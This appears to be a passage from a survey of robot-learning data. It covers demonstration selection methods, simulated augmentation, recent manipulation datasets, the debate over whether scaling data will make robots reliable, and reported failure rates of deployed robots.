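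Choosing demonstrations for their apparent quality did much worse in both tests. The sliding motions looked cleaner because they varied less, so quality-based methods tended to keep them. A team that keeps only its neatest demonstrations may therefore throw out the behaviour that would still work after a change.

But CUPID repairs failures that someone has already seen. The researchers ran the policy in the changed conditions before choosing the data, so the results don't show robustness to untested changes. The datasets were small, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. Scoring the demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy, which would be a lot for a pool of a million trajectories.

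*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) avoids the robot trials by measuring how each trajectory affects prediction error on a few demonstrations of the target task. It selected from as many as 24 Open X-Embodiment datasets and found useful data even for a robot that appears in none of them. The most helpful and most harmful trajectories often looked alike and came from the same dataset or robot, so sorting the data by laboratory or appearance would not separate them. The scoring takes several times as much computation as training on all the data.

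### Altering recordings by computer

A computer can add variety to existing recordings, as long as the recorded action stays correct. Showing a scene from another angle doesn't change how the arm should move, but replacing a mug with a fork usually does. Altered recordings therefore help more with visual changes than with changes that require a new motion.

Xing and colleagues' small tests showed that new viewpoints and swapped objects can reduce shortcuts. *OXE-AugE* changes the robot shown in each recording instead, on a much larger scale. Four kinds of robot supply over 85% of Open X-Embodiment's real trajectories. The software cuts the original arm out of each frame and fills in the background. It then moves a simulated arm of another type so that its gripper follows the same path, and pastes that arm into the frame. A 50-frame clip takes about 25 seconds to process, but the average falls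 to less than a second per clip when 32 run at once. At that rate, 4.4 million such clips would take about six weeks.

The team tested robustness in simulation with the original Franka arm, adding shadows or covering parts of the image with black rectangles. Policies trained only on the original images got much worse. Policies also trained on images with other arms drawn in were much more robust, and adding four arms helped more than adding one. The researchers suggest that this teaches a policy to attend to the gripper's position relative to the object rather than to the arm's appearance. Other ways of varying the images might have a similar effect.

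On a real Franka arm, π0 improved by 45% on average and OpenVLA-OFT by 24% when they were fine-tuned on Bridge data with the robot arms redrawn instead of on the original data. With a modified gripper that neither model had seen, π0 succeeded in 82% of 40 attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 75%. Image quality matters, because redrawing the arms with an image generator instead of a simulator lowered success by 27% to 30%. The method assumes the new robot would do the task in the same way, and it doesn't accurately show objects hiding part of the arm.

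Simulators can create new places as well. *RoboHome* (2026) describes more than 20,000 simulated homes and about 750 hours of robots working in them. The test homes have different floor plans from the training homes. But the recordings cover only six tasks, and the team plans to release the dataset only after a licensing review.

### The datasets that followed

Many of the large datasets released since DROID show robots with two arms or a moving base. The table draws on *Physical AI*, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), *RxBrain* (2026), *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), and Fang and colleagues.

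| Dataset | Size | What it adds | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMIND | 107,000 trajectories | One recording procedure for single-arm, two-armed and humanoid robots | 479 tasks, 4 kinds of robot |
| AgiBot World Beta | 1,003,672 trajectories, 2,976 hours | Two-armed humanoids, using 100 copies of one robot | 217 tasks, 106 scenes |
| Galaxea Open-World | about 500 hours | A mobile two-armed robot, with an instruction for each subtask | 150 kinds of task, 50 scenes |
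| RealOmni-Open | over 13,000 hours | Two-handed housework with hand-held grippers, including touch | household tasks |
| MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM | 34,500 demonstrations, 720 hours | A two-armed setup costing under $6,000, with limits on pauses and retries | over 28 tasks, with varied objects and layouts |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k | 1,184,259 episodes, 5,025 hours | A robot that drives around between handling objects | 5 sites, 44 robots of one kind |

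Fang and colleagues call their YAM collection the largest open two-armed dataset, although AgiBot World Beta has about four times as many hours.

These releases mostly fix the inconsistent equipment and conventions of Open X-Embodiment. They do less to increase the number of places where data is recorded. AgiBot World Beta has about 9,500 trajectories per scene, 70 times as many as DROID, though the two teams may count scenes differently. *OSCAR* (2026) reports staging its tasks in five kinds of setting: homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices. In AIRoA MoMa 5k, released in November 2026, two of the five sites supply over 91% of the episodes. If Lin and colleagues' results for single tasks apply here, thousands of extra recordings in the same place will do little to make policies robust in new rooms.

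None of the figures in the table measures robustness to changed conditions. A direct test would train the same policy with and without one of these datasets and compare the two versions in familiar and changed conditions. Wang and colleagues' experiment with added data from two-armed robots didn't compare familiar and changed conditions. AIRoA MoMa 5k labels every episode with its site and robot, so a team could easily run a related test by training on four sites and testing on the fifth.

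### Who still trains on Open X-Embodiment?

Several major developers use the dataset, usually alongside newer data. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists it among nine open datasets totalling over 11,000 hours, together with DROID, AgiBot World Beta and both versions of RoboMIND. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* also includes it, citing a strong "action prior" across different robots, meaning a general sense of how robots move that later training can refine. This reason concerns adapting to new robots, not coping with changes in the scene such as a new tablecloth.

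Fang and colleagues kept only three parts of it, BC-Z, BridgeData V2 and RT-1. They value its range of robots but say that its parts vary widely in quality, control conventions and the accuracy of their instructions. The three parts, together with an earlier dataset of the team's own, supply 10% of MolmoAct2's robot training examples and are meant to add robots, camera layouts and kinds of task that the main datasets lack. Generalist, by contrast, describes training on its own recordings. For GEN-0, these already totalled 270,000 hours, about 25 times as much as Qwen's nine open datasets combined.

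### Do better models make selection less important?

A sufficiently capable model might learn to ignore bad demonstrations and irrelevant backgrounds by itself, which would make careful selection unnecessary. Some results support this. When Hejna and colleagues trained on all of BridgeData V2, their calculated weights did no better than size-proportional ones, and they suggest that the model could already fit every scene well. The calculated weights helped only after they had reduced the dataset.

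The survey *What Matters* argues more broadly that the model matters. It notes that policies often fail as soon as a scene changes, before small errors can build up, and argues that more data of the same kind won't fix this if training still rewards shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues' comparison of SmolVLA and π0 supports that view. π0.7 also tolerated low-quality episodes, but it relied on labels, so someone still had to judge the data, though not delete it.

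The evidence against relying on the model is more direct. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations that CUPID had chosen for much smaller policies, and it performed significantly better than it did after fine-tuning on the unselected data. Broad pretraining hadn't kept π0 from picking up the unreliable way of moving the bin. *ATHENA* (2026) has since adapted CUPID's scoring method to π0 itself. Sima and colleagues also found that the weights from their small policy helped a seven-billion-parameter model.

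How much selection helps also depends on the task. In Agia and colleagues' simulated tests, 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on a task that involved fitting a part onto a peg.

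## Will more data close the remaining gap?

Careful selection makes existing recordings more useful, but it can't add situations that nobody recorded. Roboticists disagree about whether much larger datasets will be enough to make robots dependable or whether something else is also needed. A major robotics conference in Atlanta closed with a formal debate on the question in May 2025, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*.

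Three of the best-known participants in the wider dispute have a commercial interest in the answer. Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines that combine learning with conventional engineering. Rodney Brooks, whose earlier companies built the Baxter and Sawyer robots used in RoboNet, now builds wheeled warehouse robots.

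### The case for scale

Some results support scaling. Policies made steadily fewer errors in new places as their training covered more places, and human video became more useful as robot pretraining grew broader. Generalist compares its progress with that of language models. GPT-2 could attempt many tasks but was seldom useful in products, while the larger GPT-3 was good enough for some paid work, such as writing advertisements. The company expects each new generation of its robot models to master harder tasks in the same way. However, the comparison is a weak guide to reliability, because a draft advertisement is useful even if someone has to correct it.

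In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine said that nobody knows how much data robots need. He thinks it is more useful to ask how much they need to start doing useful work, because that work produces more data, which improves the robots further. Roboticists call this a data flywheel. Levine argues that household tasks suit it better than driving does, because a robot that fumbles a T-shirt can notice the mistake, fix it and learn from it, whereas a driving mistake may be impossible to undo. His median estimate for robots that can run a household by themselves was five years.

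When Patel asked Levine why the company didn't simply hire 100 times as many operators, Levine replied that doing so would add skills, but that robustness, speed and good handling of unusual cases depend on finding the right kinds of data to collect. Generalist also reports that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. Both positions fit Lin and colleagues' finding that extra demonstrations in the same room soon stop helping.

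In 2026, after the release of π0.7, Levine was optimistic but less willing to predict when such a system might be ready for real use. He said that progress was faster than he had expected but that the question was very hard to answer, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025) accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*, he asks how long that will take:

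1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year.
3. At that rate, a robot dataset of equal size would take about 100,000 years.

Goldberg doesn't give the reading speed behind the first step. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, which makes 100,000 years of reading day and night equal to about 20 trillion tokens. Sawtell-Rickson's own total is 20,000 years, so the size of the gap depends heavily on whose training data one counts.

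The third step is already out of date because it assumes collection never speeds up. In November 2025, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of recordings per year. By April 2026, it had over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years.

| Rate of collection | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year, as Goldberg assumes | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours a week | about 1,700 years |
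| Starting from 57 years of data and doubling it every year | about 11 years |

However, Generalist's pretraining data comes from people wearing recording devices, while Goldberg's estimate covers video paired with a robot's own motor commands. He doubts that other sources can replace this paired data. He argues that simulators get friction and small deformations wrong, and that software can't yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary web video, such as the roughly 35,000 years of it he estimates is on YouTube. Generalist's results weaken his objection to specially recorded human data, but not to YouTube video.

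Deployed robots might supply the missing data if their work is varied enough. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If each recorded 2,000 working hours a year, together they would produce about 3,700 years of data annually. But the data would have little variety if the robots repeated a few tasks in a few warehouses. Goldberg notes that most industrial robots do extremely repetitive work and that companies save little of the data.

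The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* describes another way to shrink the gap. It sets a target of two trillion useful tokens and assumes a robot produces one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years of non-stop work, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle and uninformative time. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by another 10 for human video to get 0.7 years.

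The last two divisions assume that the benefits of simulation and human video multiply. If they add instead, each robot-year comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, which makes 21 years of data rather than 100, and the project takes 3.3 years. The post estimates the cost at around a billion dollars and warns that sufficiently varied tasks would be hard to find.

All these calculations assume that robots need about as much data as language models. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg argues that they need more because physical tasks are more complex. Levine adds that successive moments in a robot recording are so alike that each carries little information. But robot data doesn't have to teach a VLA what a cup looks like, and π0.5 reached its result in unfamiliar homes with about 400 hours of mobile-robot data on top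 of its other training. The amount needed is therefore unknown, and the 100,000-year figure is more useful as a measure of how little robot data exists than as a forecast.

In January 2026, Goldberg told Jim Euchner that he still considers the data shortage the central obstacle (Goldberg and Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*). The shortage is most severe for shared datasets. Karl Pertsch, who worked on several of them, estimates in IBM Think's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that Open X-Embodiment contains about 2,000 hours, or less than three months. AIRoA MoMa 5k is larger, at 5,025 hours, but that is only about 1% of Generalist's private collection.

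### The missing sense of touch

Brooks argues that most projects are collecting the wrong kind of data. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes a person who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and video of a hand records none of what they sense.

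Brooks also disputes the lesson that others draw from speech, vision and language. He argues that learning succeeded in each field because engineers had first found a good way to represent the raw signal. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and separate it into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks are designed to recognize a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Language models receive text already divided into meaningful pieces. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch, so Brooks expects that more video alone won't produce dexterity. He predicts that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

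Robots have since improved at delicate work. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult manipulation challenges in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. The title echoes a list of everyday tasks that Brooks had cited as beyond current robots. The company fine-tuned its model for the challenges, so it is unclear how well the skills would transfer to other tasks. Folding laundry is also a weak counterexample to Brooks. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that towels and T-shirts need little force and only one to three centimetres of precision.

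Brooks's argument explains only some kinds of brittleness. Touch would help when a carrot is heavier or more slippery than it looks, or when someone has moved the weight inside a recycling bin, since the camera can't show these differences. Touch would help much less with a policy that reaches in the wrong direction because its external camera has moved.

### Situations too rare to record

Goldberg's other argument, which he made on the podcast 80,000 Hours, is that situations multiply faster than anyone can record them. An object's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, and a hand with fingers brings the total to about 20. Trying ten values of each number would require a million combinations for six numbers and 10²⁰ for 20. He says language is much simpler because it is a single sequence drawn from about 20,000 common words.

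That comparison doesn't settle whether recording can keep up, which depends on how well policies recombine what they have learned. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁸⁶ different 20-word sequences, and language models handle this variety by combining familiar parts in new ways. Many hand positions are also so close together that they call for almost the same movement.

The evidence on whether more data will close the gap is mixed. Levine describes a laundry robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident and put the second back in the bin, which his team hadn't expected. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had collected no demonstrations for. They searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related recordings in DROID. Given only the instruction, π0.7 did part of the task. It did much better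 when a person coached it step by step. The few loosely related recordings evidently helped, but not enough for the robot to finish the task alone. In the planned-collection experiments, too, policies recombined some factors much more easily than others.

A power law in the number of environments describes only average performance, so it doesn't establish whether more data will close the remaining gap. Suppose one home in 1,000 has an unusual drawer latch. If a team records in 100 homes, there is a 90% chance that the latch never appears. With the 1,191 environments that Lin and colleagues calculated were needed for a score of 0.99, the chance is still 30%. Always failing on the latch would lower a policy's average success by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would barely show in the curve.

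Rare things matter because there are so many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 rare things, each present in one home in 1,000, so that an average home has one. After training in 100 homes, a robot would meet an average of 0.9 unfamiliar ones in each new home. After 1,000 homes the average falls to 0.37, and after 3,000 to 0.05. In this example, more data eventually covers the rare cases, but only if the robot can learn each one from a single encounter.

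### Reliability over many steps

Even small error rates matter when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and the robot can't recover from a failure, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows the results for a 20-step task and for a household robot that does 50 such tasks a day.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Failed tasks per day |
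|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 32 |
| 99% | 82% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.1 |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99.9% requires an error rate 50 times smaller. If errors followed the power laws that Lin and colleagues fitted for new environments, this would take about 100 times as many environments at the pouring task's rate, and about 4,400 times as many at the mouse task's. The limits of those fits matter even more this far beyond the tested range, so these figures only roughly indicate how many more environments the last few percentage points could require.

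Recovering from failures can be much easier than preventing them. If a robot with a 95% success rate per step notices each failure and retries once with the same chance of success, its success rate rises to 99.75% per step, and from 36% to 95% over 20 steps. This supports Levine's emphasis on correctable mistakes. Generalist says that its robots improvise recoveries unlike anything in their training data, such as using the second hand to adjust a washer that has slipped in the first. But a second try helps only if the first failure was partly bad luck. A policy that misses because the camera has moved will probably miss again in the same way.

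### Engineering and practice on the job

Goldberg proposes that engineers combine learned policies with older methods, such as geometric motion planning and feedback control, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The robots can then collect data while they work. The older methods divide a problem into modules, so engineers can test and repair each part separately. An account of the Atlanta debate by CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, includes a similar view that robots will probably need both data and models, though there is no agreement yet on which should lead.

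Software can use geometry to account for a moved camera if it knows the camera's new position, and supplying that position restored performance in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Rare objects and awkward drawer handles are harder to account for with a formula. Goldberg recommends starting with jobs such as package sorting, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change.

Reinforcement learning is another way to make robots more reliable, because it lets them learn from their own successes and failures instead of only copying people. Physical Intelligence introduced one such method in November 2025 and another in March 2026. The second speeds up precise tasks after a few hours of practice. The company later used experience from the first method to train π0.7, which matched the success rates of policies specialised for laundry, espresso and box building. Practice improves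 a policy's performance on the tasks and in the places where the robot practises, but it can also make the policy worse with objects very different from those it practised on.

### Failure rates at work

*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) gives figures from two customers' working robots. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model failed. If that figure is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's pretraining halved the number of human interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

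Goldberg says that Ambi's robots drop a package a few times an hour. The company collected 22 years of robot data while sorting over 100 million packages, or about 520 packages an hour. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about one in 170, or 0.6%. That is good for a machine with staff nearby, but a task with 20 consecutive steps, each failing at that rate, would succeed only about 89% of the time.

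Generalist reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention and folded T-shirts 86 times in a row. If these were ordinary runs rather than the best of several, the true failure rates are probably below about 0.2% for packing blocks and 3.5% for folding T-shirts. The company acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried fall short of 99% success and that some uses need more than that.

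These records show that robots can do paid or repetitive work with limited help, and Weave's supports the idea that deployment produces useful data. But the records don't measure robustness in unfamiliar places. Weave improved its results by adding data from its own robots doing the same job. Neither Weave nor Ultra reports a separate intervention rate for the first days at a new site. That rate, recorded before anyone adds data from the site, would show how much of a robot's reliability carries over to a new building.
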